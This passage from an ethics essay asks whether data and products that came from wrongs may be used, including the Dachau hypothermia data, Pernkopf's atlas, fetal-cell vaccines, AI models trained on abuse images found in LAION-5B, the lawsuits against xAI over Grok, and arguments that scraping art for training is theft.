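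Pozos's evidence helps to show that the Dachau results were accurate, but it also makes them less necessary. If volunteers can confirm a finding about alcohol, textbook writers can cite the volunteer studies instead. The Dachau results are irreplaceable only at temperatures that would endanger a volunteer's life, where nobody can ethically repeat the experiments. A source that is accurate wherever it can be checked deserves some trust elsewhere, but much less if the experimenters may have invented figures. Some of the most practical advice didn't depend on the experiments on prisoners. A Russian scientist had reported in 1894 that rapid warming worked best in animals, and a German team had rediscovered this with guinea pigs.

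All of this concerns whether the results are reliable, not whether using them is wrong. If Rascher's notebooks had been flawless, Berger's objection would disappear, but the prisoners' families would have just as much reason to object. The Conversation points out that calling the data useless is a tempting way to avoid the moral question.

### Arguments about using them

One argument for using the results is that data are morally neutral. A temperature reading is no less accurate because a murderer took it. But opponents object only to what researchers do with the reading.

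Another argument is that using the results brings some good out of the prisoners' deaths. Giubilini, Minerva and colleagues (2021), in *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, report a suggestion that it could honour the victims, and say that some Holocaust survivors accepted this if the benefit to humanity was clear and significant. Other survivors disagreed. It is uncomfortable to find meaning in the prisoners' usefulness as research subjects, because that is how the doctors at Dachau valued them. Murder victims sometimes become organ donors, but normally the donor or the family has agreed, so the comparison doesn't support using the results. A survivor can reasonably hope that some good will come of the experiments, but a researcher who wants the data is poorly placed to say that the dead would feel honoured.

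Pozos eventually decided against using the data. He argues that treating them as a scientific benchmark implies that the people who died were physiological specimens and not human beings. The doctors at Dachau killed people to obtain exactly the figures that a later researcher would be using. A defender might compare the researcher to engineers who study fatal car crashes without insulting the passengers, but nobody caused those crashes to obtain measurements. Kaveny asks whether someone uses what the wrongdoer was trying to produce, and the researcher would be doing so, which counts against the researcher.

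Still, this is not a reason to refuse in every case. If a table from Dachau were the only way to save a child who had fallen through ice, it is hard to believe that a doctor should let the child die to avoid disrespecting the prisoners. The Conversation argues that whether use is acceptable depends on whether society has broadly met its obligations to the victims, which include recognition, punishment of those responsible, compensation, and a refusal to forget or whitewash what happened. If it has, doctors might use the data openly while condemning how the Nazis got them, but secret use would still be wrong.

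Openness about unethical research can also offend people. The letter *Nazi science* (1991) complained that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had printed an extensive account of the Dachau data to justify its stand against publishing them. But Berger probably could not have shown that the results were unreliable without describing them.

The last common objection is that using the results rewards the method or makes it seem normal. Using them can't reward Rascher, whom the SS killed in April 1945, but it might influence someone else. Pozos describes helping the US Navy test protective suits during the Gulf War. The volunteers had all consented and none came to harm, but he noticed how easily the urgency of war made him want to do as much as possible for the troops. A scientist under that kind of pressure might be more willing to act unethically after seeing colleagues accept results from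 people who had done so. This is plausible, but scientists cited the Dachau data for decades, and there seems to be no evidence that the citations led anyone to repeat the experiments. The objection is stronger when the wrongdoers are still at work and want customers.

Some philosophers think a connection with a wrong can morally taint people who contributed nothing to it. Kwame Anthony Appiah explored this idea in a 1980s essay on racism and moral pollution, and Marina Oshana defended a version of it in *Moral Taint* (2006). Suppose a hypothermia researcher discovers that her late supervisor learned his methods from one of the Dachau doctors. She isn't to blame, yet she may feel she should make her view of the connection clear. Her colleagues might think less of her if she said it had nothing to do with her.

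But they would be criticising her indifference, which she can change. The idea also applies to too many people if a connection is enough by itself. Heart surgeons cited the Dachau results in the 1950s, so many patients have some connection with the camp. Association seems to give people a reason to acknowledge a wrong and distance themselves from it, but not usually a reason to give up what the wrong helped to produce.

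### The American Medical Association's conditions

The American Medical Association adopted a rule close to Moe's. Schweikart and Chaet (2021), in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics’ Opinions*, set it out. Doctors should "virtually never" publish data from unethical experiments. They may do so in rare cases if rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other data of the kind exist, and people would certainly die without the knowledge. Anyone who relies on this exception should also:

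- disclose that the studies fell short of current ethical standards;
- describe clearly what was unethical about them;
- give compelling ethical reasons for using the data;
- pay respect to the victims.

Pozos's original proposal would probably have failed this test. Researchers disagreed about the validity of the data, and nobody could show that a particular person would certainly die without them. Certainty is a demanding standard, since medical knowledge usually improves a patient's chances without guaranteeing an outcome. Caplan's own test is looser, allowing use when there is no other way to save lives or prevent disability or intense suffering.

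### A book of anatomy

The difference between the two tests matters in the case of Eduard Pernkopf's anatomical atlas. Pernkopf was a Viennese anatomist with ties to the Nazi regime, and some of the atlas's detailed drawings show the bodies of people the regime had executed. Schweikart and Chaet describe a surgeon who consulted the atlas before operating on a patient with unbearable nerve pain, who was then free of pain for the first time in years. Nobody's life was clearly at stake, so the surgeon's decision is easier to defend on Caplan's test than on the association's, and for that reason Caplan's seems the better rule.

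Many surgeons appear to agree. In a survey of 182 nerve surgeons by Andrew Yee and colleagues, published in 2019, about 13% were using the atlas and about 69% were comfortable using it once they knew its history. Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, considered the same question under Jewish law in a 2017 ruling known as the Vienna Protocol. He concluded that surgeons may use the drawings to save lives, provided they disclose what the drawings are.

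Libraries had to decide what to do with their copies of Pernkopf's anatomy atlas. In 1997 the University of Vienna wrote to libraries that owned it, explaining Pernkopf's Nazi connections and leaving them to decide "whether and in what way" to use it. *Body of evidence*, written by librarians who had a copy of this letter, describes how their library moved its volumes from the ordinary shelves to its history of medicine collection. The librarians saw a chance to use them to teach medical students about ethics.

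### Vaccines and two abortions

Manufacturers grow the viruses for several vaccines in cells descended from two fetuses aborted in the 1960s. The cells multiply in the laboratory, so making more vaccine doesn't require another abortion. The Catholic Church regards abortion as a grave wrong. Many people disagree, but the Church's reasoning about the vaccines is relevant to anyone who thinks a useful product began with a wrong.

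The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Moral Reflections on Vaccines Prepared from Cells Derived from Aborted Human Fetuses* (2006) assigns different responsibilities to those who make, market and use the vaccines. It condemns making and marketing them in principle, because this could encourage more abortions. It holds that parents who have a child vaccinated cooperate only materially and very remotely with the original abortion. In its view, they should use an alternative if there is one and otherwise press for one. Until one is available, they may accept the vaccine if refusing it would seriously endanger their children or other people.

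Refusing a rubella vaccine can be very harmful. Rubella often damages a fetus when a pregnant woman catches it, and the academy says that the American epidemic of 1964 led to 11,250 miscarriages and abortions and 2,100 deaths of newborn babies. A Japanese institute made alternative vaccines with cells from rabbits and quail, but American parents did not have that option, so using the same vaccine could be permissible in the United States and wrong in Japan.

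The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) sets a stricter rule for researchers. It rejects the idea that scientists may use such cells simply because other people, working independently, obtained them. According to the congregation, someone who disapproves of an injustice but accepts its product for their own work is being inconsistent and may make the injustice look acceptable. It allows that grave reasons can justify use, for example by parents whose children's health is in danger.

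In 2017 the academy went further in favour of users. It found no "morally relevant cooperation" between people who use the vaccines now and abortion, according to the Vatican Covid-19 Commission's *Vaccine for all. 20 points for a fairer and healthier world* (2020). The congregation's *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (2020) was more cautious. It still called vaccination a remote form of cooperation, acceptable because the danger was grave and people often could not choose a vaccine free of ethical objections. It added that taking the vaccine should not imply approval of abortion or of using the cells.

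Giubilini and colleagues think that these concerns should not slow research down. They argue that even if obtaining the cells was wrong, a causal link to that wrong is not enough to make present research wrong, and that people die when research is delayed. They also suggest that if abortion is a serious wrong, refusing to use the cells could itself show disrespect to the fetus. This suggestion is no more convincing than the claim that the Dachau prisoners would feel honoured, but the argument about delay doesn't depend on it.

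### Cooling curves and training data

When a journal prints a warning beside a cooling curve, readers who object to the curve can leave it out. An AI developer can't provide a similar note listing which photographs shaped the spout in a picture of a teapot. It can disclose how it collected the training data as a whole, and the card company can pass this on to its customers. But the same notice would then appear on every picture, including those that the wrongly obtained photographs hardly affected, and people tend to ignore a warning that appears on everything.

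Medicine has not kept its sources as separate as this contrast suggests. Papers from the 1950s to the 1980s cited the Dachau results under the name of an intelligence subcommittee, without indicating what they were. Caplan says that such information silently becomes part of general medical knowledge. Mydske and Thomassen may have found an example. Many papers warn against actively warming very cold patients before they reach hospital, mostly without citing a source, and Mydske and Thomassen suspect that some of the reasoning comes from Dachau. But one of Napoleon's army surgeons had given a similar warning after the retreat from Moscow, so it is impossible to say how much the Dachau experiments contributed.

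A photograph with a diffuse influence on a model is in much the same position. Doctors have not responded by abandoning everything they know about hypothermia. Caplan advises people to teach the history honestly and to cite and describe the information carefully. Labeling each result would be a better remedy, but once the sources have mixed, people can only be open about the body of knowledge as a whole.

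Necessity is also harder to judge for a model. The medical association's rule covers one set of data used for one purpose, whereas people might use the same AI model to read hospital scans and to illustrate birthday cards. The Vatican's approach fits better because it depends on what each person needs and what else they could use. It also implies that a user's good excuse does not excuse the developer.

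A finished model resembles a cell line in that anyone with the weights can copy them indefinitely without taking anything more from the people whose data went into them. But many developers continue to collect data, so the worry that use will encourage further wrongs is more serious for a subscription to such a developer's service than for a rubella vaccine, and much more serious than for a table of temperatures from 1942.

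The wrongs also differ in seriousness. It would be excessive to insist that lives be at stake before anyone uses a model trained on copied landscape paintings. Photographs of abuse are closer to the Dachau data because they record the wrong itself, as the cooling curves do.

Finally, many of the people whose data developers took are still alive. Caplan recalls that survivors' views carried great weight at the Minnesota conference, and that people seemed to invoke them less often as the survivors died. An illustrator can say now whether she minds a hospital using a model trained on her drawings, so nobody has to guess what would honour her. A letter asking permission might distress victims of abuse, so a developer should probably not send them one. Some of the people it can ask will agree and others will refuse, as the survivors did. A surgeon can avoid a drawing of a particular person, but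 the users of a trained model can't choose to rely only on the people who agreed. A developer that asks before training can avoid this problem by leaving out the work of anyone who refuses.

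## Do images from a model trained on abuse material continue the abuse?

The children in child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could not consent to the abuse or to any later use of the pictures, so no developer could get valid permission from them. Some people defend the copying of drawings, but using CSAM is plainly wrong. It is harder to say whether a model's images continue that wrong. The answer may differ for a picture of a known victim, a picture of a child who doesn't exist, and a picture of a teapot.

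### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the open web. LAION, a non-profit, published it for anyone to use in training models, and Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that the dataset included many hundreds of known abuse images.

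Thiel's team at Stanford relied mainly on hashes, short codes that software calculates from files. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a resized or slightly altered copy. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so the researchers could find matches without viewing any abuse, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains. They reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and to a similar Canadian centre, which confirmed matches where it could. Other software flagged images that were not on the lists, and outside bodies verified many of those too.

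The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers called the total "a significant undercount", which is plausible because a hash list covers only images already identified. But the confirmed instances are about one in five million of the dataset's five billion entries, and even if the true number were a hundred times higher, the proportion would be one in 50,000.

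Thiel's report was cautious about how such a small share affects a model. A model that has learned about children from ordinary pictures and about sex from adult pornography can combine the two, so it might produce abusive images even if its developer had left out every abuse photograph. The report said that the photographs probably still had some influence, and warned that some appeared repeatedly as identical copies, which could reinforce the images of particular victims. As with books, repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the average of one in five million is a poor guide to the risk for someone whose picture is in the dataset many times.

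404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported that LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version. LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that abuse images might be getting into their datasets, according to public chat messages that 404 Media found. Their conduct was morally worse than that of a buyer who never thought to ask, because they suspected the problem and published anyway.

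Amazon's case is different because the company says it removed suspected abuse images before training. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of these images in data it collected for AI training during 2025, and had reported them to NCMEC. If Amazon did remove them all, its models learned nothing from them, and the original wrong can't have reached the models' outputs through the weights. Amazon also said it set its scans to flag too much, so its total includes false alarms and isn't comparable with the number of confirmed images in LAION-5B. It would not say where the material came from, which makes it harder for investigators to find the children.

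### Why American law treats identical pictures differently

American judges have spent more than forty years working out why the state may ban abuse images, and much of their reasoning also works as a moral argument. An appeal court discussed the main decisions in an August 2026 judgment, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces in full.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban the sale of images of child sexual abuse even if the images were not legally obscene. One of its reasons was that the images are a permanent record of the abuse, and circulating them adds to the harm to the children. Another was that selling them gives people a financial motive to abuse more children.

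People harm the victim again when they copy a photograph of the abuse, pass it on or look at it, but the photograph does no harm while it is locked in an evidence room. The argument about a permanent record comes close to implying that a picture can repeat a wrong by itself.

Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio*, the Court let states punish people for keeping abuse images at home. A 1969 decision, *Stanley v. Georgia*, protects people who keep obscene material at home, because the state has no business controlling their thoughts. The Court made an exception for Ohio's law because the law was meant to protect children rather than to control what people think.

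Congress then banned computer-generated images that merely appeared to show minors. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down that ban because nobody had used a child to make such images. The law can therefore treat two identical-looking pictures differently because of how they were made. If neither is obscene, the state may ban a photograph of a real child but must allow a digital artist's picture that looks exactly the same.

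The moral argument is that an abuse photograph wrongs a child because someone abused the child to make it and because other people keep looking at it. Neither is true of a purely virtual picture, so it doesn't wrong a child in these ways, though there may be other reasons to condemn it.

The government had also argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, and that the images encouraged abuse, supported the market for real images, and made real ones harder to prosecute. The Court rejected all four arguments. It thought the market argument implausible, since few people would risk prison by abusing a child to make images if a computer could produce an acceptable substitute.

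That reply assumes that the images can be made without the real pictures. A digital artist in 2002 could work from imagination, but an image generator learns from photographs, possibly including photographs of abuse. "Made without a child" could therefore mean that the picture shows no real child, that nobody abused a child to make it, or that no photograph of an abused child contributed to it. An AI image of an invented child might meet the first two descriptions but not the third.

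Failing the third test does not by itself bring the picture under *Ferber*'s argument about a permanent record, because a picture of an invented child records nobody's abuse and circulating it exposes no victim. *Ferber*'s argument about motives might still apply if making such pictures led people to seek out more photographs of abuse.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

Prosecutors say Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children who don't exist and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a child. He argued that *Stanley* protected him from the possession charge, and the trial judge agreed.

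On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision. Lee (2026) wrote for the three judges in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that the law against possessing such images is unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's private possession at home. The other charges were not part of the appeal and remain in place.

The government repeated the arguments the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. It pointed out that AI images now look real, and that investigators may waste time searching for children who don't exist. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying such an old decision to new technology, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it. The 2002 decision had left room for stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse, but the judges found that the government had not supplied any, and that the research they looked at themselves was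 inconclusive.

The government also conceded that Anderegg's images did not show an actual child and could not "be linked to an actual child". The first point was probably right. It is less clear that the images had no link of any kind to an actual child. Thiel found abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, so photographs of real victims may have shifted the weights that Anderegg used. But nobody in the case tried to trace his images to particular training photographs, and a slight shift in the weights is not what lawyers usually mean by a link to a child.

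Lee also wrote a separate opinion, which Judge Kolar joined, that does discuss training data. Lee noted that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset, and suggested that the market for AI-generated abuse images may therefore affect demand for real ones to train models on. That would raise many of the concerns that led the Supreme Court to allow the ban in *Osborne*, but Lee thought the record "insufficient" to decide the matter.

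The concern in the opinion is that someone might abuse children in future to supply more training data. The opinion includes no claim that every image from such a model has a real victim. If Lee is right, virtual images could increase demand for real ones, whereas the Supreme Court had expected them to reduce it.

The concern about creating demand for abuse images fits LAION-5B poorly. LAION gathered the abuse images along with billions of other pictures and paid nobody for them, and a developer who wanted a general image generator had no use for them. The concern is more plausible when someone deliberately trains a model on real abuse images and then looks for new ones to improve it. Even then, a finished model works without further photographs, so the demand would come from people building or improving models, not from each picture a model generates.

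Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, agrees that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. Whatever the Court decides, *Anderegg* was about what the government may punish. *Stanley* protects people at home partly because searching their bookshelves would be a serious intrusion, which is no reason to approve of what they keep there.

### A survivor's suit against xAI

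The day after the *Anderegg* decision, a survivor using the name Jane Doe 1 sued Elon Musk's company xAI in a federal court in California. Her abuser made images of her before she was old enough for school, and they have circulated online since at least the early 2000s. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, Doe alleges that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on abuse images of her and that Grok has produced new ones. The Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports that she also claims xAI used images Grok generated as further training material.

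Doe wants to represent thousands of other victims. According to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), she is seeking damages under Masha's Law, which allows victims of federal child pornography offences to recover at least $150,000 per violation. She also wants the court to order the company to destroy any illegal material it holds and to stop Grok from producing more. If the class had 2,000 members and a court found one violation against each, damages would be at least $300 million.

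These are allegations, and xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. In January, before this suit, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok.

Doe's claim about training will be hard to prove without access to xAI's dataset. Her lawyers say the dataset included files with well-known hashes, but the complaint gives little detail. They also point out that Grok's terms of service treat anything people post on X as training material. If a court lets them check the dataset, a matching hash would be good evidence that it contained one of the old files. The match would not show that a particular new picture came from that file, because a new picture has a different hash.

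The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated images of Doe, according to the complaint. Those images alone don't show what Grok was trained on, since Grok can also alter a photograph that a user supplies. If xAI trained Grok on the old images, xAI used the record of Doe's abuse. If a user supplied one, the user used that record, and xAI provided the tool and the means of publishing the result. Doe would have a serious grievance either way, but against different people and for different reasons.

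Another lawsuit shows that a victim's complaint can have little to do with training data. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI earlier in 2026, and others later joined them. One of those who joined is a woman from Wyoming, now in her twenties, whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images, according to Michigan Public (2026). She would have just as much reason to object if xAI had trained Grok only on pictures given with consent.

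This group has also sued Stability AI. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser allege that the company trained early versions of its models on a dataset known to contain abuse images. But the images may not have been known about at the time, because Stability AI released the first versions of Stable Diffusion in 2022 and Thiel published the findings at the end of 2023. How far the company is to blame depends heavily on what it knew or suspected when it trained the models.

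### Pictures of known victims

If a model reproduces a photograph of abuse, anyone who shares the output is circulating a copy of the original record. *Ferber*'s argument then applies unchanged, even though the copy came from a model rather than a disk.

A new picture of the same victim does not record a real event, but it is still a sexual picture of her that other people can share. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court did not rule on a similar kind of image, computer-altered pictures of real children, but it noted that these "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the images in *Ferber*.

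The harm can also return through notices to victims. NCMEC keeps a database of abuse images, and people in them can receive a notice when investigators find a copy in a criminal case. The database now includes AI-generated images of the three Tennessee plaintiffs. In their complaint, the plaintiffs say they will probably receive these notices for the rest of their lives, each about another defendant who had such files, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*.

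But the harm goes beyond the distress of being told. A survivor who declined the notices would avoid some of the anxiety, but strangers would still be looking at pictures of her. People generally think a voyeur wrongs someone even if they never find out, and the same seems true here.

Pictures of known victims can therefore continue the abuse because of whom they show. A model might also produce a face that combines several victims or happens to resemble a child who was never in the training data. In these cases, whether other people could recognise someone is probably a better test than which photographs influenced the weights. If a boy's classmates recognise him in a generated picture, it hardly matters to him that the likeness was an accident.

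### Pictures of invented children

Suppose one developer trains an image generator only on lawful pictures, and another includes photographs of abuse in the training data. Both models produce the same sexual image of a child who doesn't exist. Most reasons for condemning the image apply whichever model made it. Someone could use it to persuade a real child that abuse is normal, and investigators could end up searching for a child who doesn't exist. American courts have not accepted these reasons as grounds for punishing private possession, but a reason too weak to justify a prison sentence can still be a good reason not to make an image.

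The image from the second model raises another objection. One of Kaveny's questions about appropriation is whether someone who uses the result of a wrong shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An abuser took the photographs for sexual use, and the generated image has the same use. A survivor could fairly say that the developer has turned the record of her abuse into a way of making more of what her abuser wanted. Tech Policy Press' *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* describes such a model as a possible source of "digital revictimization".

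That is a serious complaint against a developer who knew about the photographs and a user who chose the model because of them, but it doesn't establish that the image continues her abuse. The image doesn't show her, nobody who sees it learns anything about her, and the model might have produced much the same thing without her photographs. It would be more accurate to say that the developer exploited the abuse.

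This also explains why the training data don't matter much to the overall verdict. Someone who discovered that the image came from the first model, which was trained on entirely lawful data, would have no reason to think it acceptable.

### Teapots from the same model

A picture of a teapot from the second model shows no victim, so it doesn't continue anyone's abuse. But if the model's weights have memorised an abuse photograph, anyone with a copy of them could use them to reproduce it. A developer who keeps distributing those weights may be helping to circulate the photograph, even if nearly all of the model's users only want pictures of teapots. The same may be true of someone who uploads an old copy for others to download, but not of someone who only runs one at home.

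*Osborne* lets states punish people for keeping abuse photographs, even if they never show them to anyone. Having a model trained on such photographs is different because, unlike someone who keeps photographs, most people who download a model have no way of knowing what it has memorised. They can't fairly be blamed for what they can't discover, but they have a good reason to choose a model whose developer checked the training data, whatever they plan to make with it.

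### Intimate pictures of adults

LAION-5B also contained intimate pictures of adults that other people had published or gathered without consent. Thiel's report mentions these pictures but notes that their legality varies more from place to place. They are also much harder to count than sexual images of children, which are abusive regardless of consent. A nude photograph of an adult may look the same whether or not she agreed to its publication. Prabhu and Birhane's check of ImageNet by eye would have missed an ordinary-looking photograph that a former partner posted out of spite.

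Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns what models produce. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, and that over 23,000 of them appeared to show children. One woman says that Grok made a sexualised picture of her during that period and posted it on X, where it stayed for three days. She missed work while trying to get it removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

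The woman also alleges that xAI did not filter sexual content out of Grok's training data. Even if this is true, we can infer little from it about consent, because such a filter would remove pictures of paid models who had agreed to everything, along with stolen ones. In effect, she alleges that the filter would have made Grok less able to produce the picture of her.

At least two groups may have a complaint about such a picture. The woman it shows has the more obvious complaint, and she would have it even if every nude photograph in the training data came from a willing model. Minnesota has banned technology that makes these pictures, with a fine of $500,000 for each instance, and Musk has sued to overturn the ban on free speech grounds. The ban targets what the technology does to the people in the pictures, so a developer could not avoid it by using better training data.

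The other group is the women whose stolen pictures helped the model learn what naked bodies look like. Their complaint is easiest to assess when the output shows an adult who doesn't exist. Many people would condemn a sexual picture of an invented child whatever its history, but see nothing wrong with a nude picture of an invented adult. If the picture of the adult is objectionable, its history is probably the reason.

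Suppose a developer trained an image generator on a million nude photographs, including one of each of a hundred women whom voyeurs had secretly photographed. These women can reasonably complain that the developer used their photographs for much the same purpose as the voyeurs did, but not that a picture the model generates exposes them. If the developer had used a hundred photographs of consenting models instead, the output would probably look the same and these women would have nothing to object to, so the developer had an excellent reason to leave their photographs out. Someone who sees a generated picture without knowing where the training photographs came from has not wronged them.

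## Was training on scraped art and pirated books a wrong, and does it reach the outputs?

Many people defend training models on drawings and novels, while hardly anyone defends training them on photographs of abuse. If those defenders are right, the training involved no wrong that could taint the outputs. *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (Hogg and Garcia, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 artists signed a newspaper advertisement in January 2026 calling generative AI "theft". It isn't obvious what was stolen, though, because the artists still have their pictures.

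### The labour-theft argument

Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, first rules out two answers. A heist deprives the owner of a painting, and scraping doesn't. Plagiarism takes the credit for someone's work. A user can commit it by passing off a memorised picture as their own, but models reproduce pictures too rarely for this to be the main complaint. Goetze concludes that developers stole labour, and builds the case on John Locke's seventeenth-century theory of property:

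1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that anyone may use owns the result.
3. Artists work on such materials, including language, ideas, techniques and pictures that are out of copyright.
4. Artists therefore own the works they make.
5. Nobody may make a product out of another person's property without permission.
6. Developers made image generators out of billions of works without permission.
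7. Developers therefore had no right to use those works, and stole the labour that went into them.

Goetze quotes a digital artist who compares AI developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. The bread is unchanged, but the farmer loses part of their income. This complaint differs from Karl Marx's complaint that employers pay workers less than their work is worth, because the artists never worked for the developers.

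The fifth step is the doubtful one. A company that copies an illustrator's drawing does not deprive her of it, as someone who takes a farmer's wheat deprives him of the wheat. Artists also learn from the work of living colleagues, which is not free for anyone to take. If every use of an owned work needs permission, then a student who learns to draw hands by studying an illustrator's website without asking is also a thief.

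Goetze accepts that this conclusion would be absurd, but replies that people share things with expectations about how others will use them. Artists who post their work expect other artists to learn from it, and generally think this is good. Until recently, most didn't know that companies were collecting their work to train models. Similarly, someone may be happy to tell friends on Facebook about a new baby but object when advertisers use the news. Goetze thinks developers needed explicit consent because no accepted practice covered what they were doing.

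This explains why the student and the developer might differ, but an unexpected use isn't always wrong. A historian who counted how often painters use blue in a million online pictures would also be doing something the painters hadn't expected, yet few people would insist that the historian get permission from each of them. Training an image generator seems worse because the product can replace the people whose work it was trained on.

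Goetze also makes this point, drawing on Locke's view that people could take things from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for everyone else. Image generators don't use pictures up, but they produce new ones so quickly that artists lose the chance to earn a living while large companies get richer. Goetze adds that this injustice would persist even if developers paid royalties. That is probably true, but it weakens the charge of theft. If artists would lose their income even to a model whose developer had paid for every picture, that loss can't show that a developer who paid nothing was stealing.

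### What artists may take from each other

Bozenhard cites a 2024 reply to the theft allegation in which Shoemaker imagines a modestly successful digital artist called David Davidson. A fan commissions a picture of Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson. Before Davidson can finish it, the fan uses the image generator Midjourney to make a version in his style in seconds, and posts it. Davidson might complain that he is losing work, that the developer is profiting from his efforts without paying him, or that he no longer controls what people make in his style.

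Shoemaker takes the loss of work seriously but doesn't think it has anything to do with theft. Power looms ruined hand weavers without using any of their cloth. Those who complain about payment are asking for something like a patent, which forbids almost any use of an invention. Patents are therefore hard to get. An inventor has to show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and only about 56% of American applications between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. Copyright comes automatically with every original drawing, and it forbids much less. If it forbade as much as a patent, painters would need licences from everyone who had influenced them, and struggling artists would probably pay out more than they received. Human artists also borrow from one another's styles all the time. Passing off a generated picture as Davidson's would wrong him, but only because of the impersonation.

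Shoemaker compares a model to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre describes the sculptures in detail, covering their heights, materials and curves. The visitor sells the notebook to a friend who sculpts. The notebook contains no sculptures, and the visitor has stolen nothing.

Unlike the visitor, who only looks, a developer begins by downloading a copy of every picture. Models also sometimes retain enough of a work to reproduce it, as the experiments with Harry Potter showed. These differences matter, but Shoemaker still seems right that "theft" is the wrong word for learning from a picture.

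Artists might still have a narrower right to stop companies, but not other artists, from training on their work. Shoemaker calls such a right ad hoc, because artists have no right to stop people from learning from their pictures and so need some reason for stopping machines.

### A right to restrict training

James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026) offers two possible reasons for such a right, which Bozenhard summarises. One relies on the premise that creators have patent-like control over their work. Someone who studies a picture can appeal to freedom of thought, which usually outweighs that control. A model has no such freedom, so nothing outweighs the creator's control when a company trains one. McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such extensive control. The argument also overlooks the freedoms of the engineers who analyse pictures with a computer and of the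 people who want to use the result. Their interests may be weaker than a student's interest in using her own mind, but they still count.

McIntyre prefers an argument about art galleries. A gallery owner can let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photographs. Likewise, a website owner can let people browse the site but forbid programs that collect training data. Because the ban is on a method of copying, the argument doesn't depend on any theory about how machines learn.

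Bozenhard objects that the gallery argument gives the right to the owner of the website, who is often not the artist. McIntyre answers that artists can sometimes negotiate with owners. Very famous artists perhaps can, but most depend on galleries for buyers and reputation, and on platforms such as Instagram for an audience. Meta, which owns Instagram, trains its own models on public posts going back to 2007, and in many countries an illustrator who objects has no practical way to opt out except to leave and lose that audience.

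This objection is serious, and a related one is that the gallery argument doesn't protect an illustrator when a fan reposts their drawing on a site whose owner doesn't mind scraping. The argument works better for pirated books, because neither the authors nor their publishers had agreed to let the pirate sites offer the books to anyone.

A legislature could create a new right over AI training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes one for copyright holders, and justifies it by the vast amounts of material that AI systems can process. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025) describes a broader "learning right", under which people could look at a work but would need permission to use it in any process that eventually led to new work. That version would restrict art students as well as developers. The same essay observes that copyright holders often talk as if they already had the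 right. If they don't, a developer who trained a model in 2022 can't have violated it, and a complaint about that training needs a different basis.

### Answering for what one borrows

Bozenhard proposes that people have "inspirational responsibility", meaning that they have to answer for how they use other creators' work. This responsibility is partly moral, as when we blame a plagiarist for taking the credit, and partly aesthetic, as when we praise James Joyce for what *Ulysses* does with Homer. We may also criticise fan fiction that adds nothing to the original. People can even be asked to explain their reading, such as a book full of misogynistic jokes. Nobody can praise or blame a model in this way or ask it for its reasons. Bozenhard thinks that creative life depends on people answering for what they borrow, and that this difference between people and models could justify restricting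 AI training without restricting human learning. Bozenhard leaves the form of the resulting right to later work.

People can answer for what they copy and models can't, but it isn't clear why this difference means that training wrongs an illustrator. A photocopier can't answer for what it copies either, so we ask the person who used it. Likewise, a developer can explain why it chose a dataset. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread over too many people, but this is still better than having nobody to ask.

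The idea is more persuasive when applied to credit. An illustrator who borrows from a colleague usually knows it and can credit them, but someone who generates a picture usually can't find out whose work shaped it, so even a conscientious user can't give credit.

### A prodigy and a private model

In the same week of June 2025, two judges in the same California court disagreed about whether training a model on books is comparable to human learning. William Alsup thought that authors who objected to training because it could lead to competing books might as well object to schools teaching children to write. Vince Chhabria thought this was a poor analogy, because teaching children to write doesn't give the public a way to produce countless competing books.

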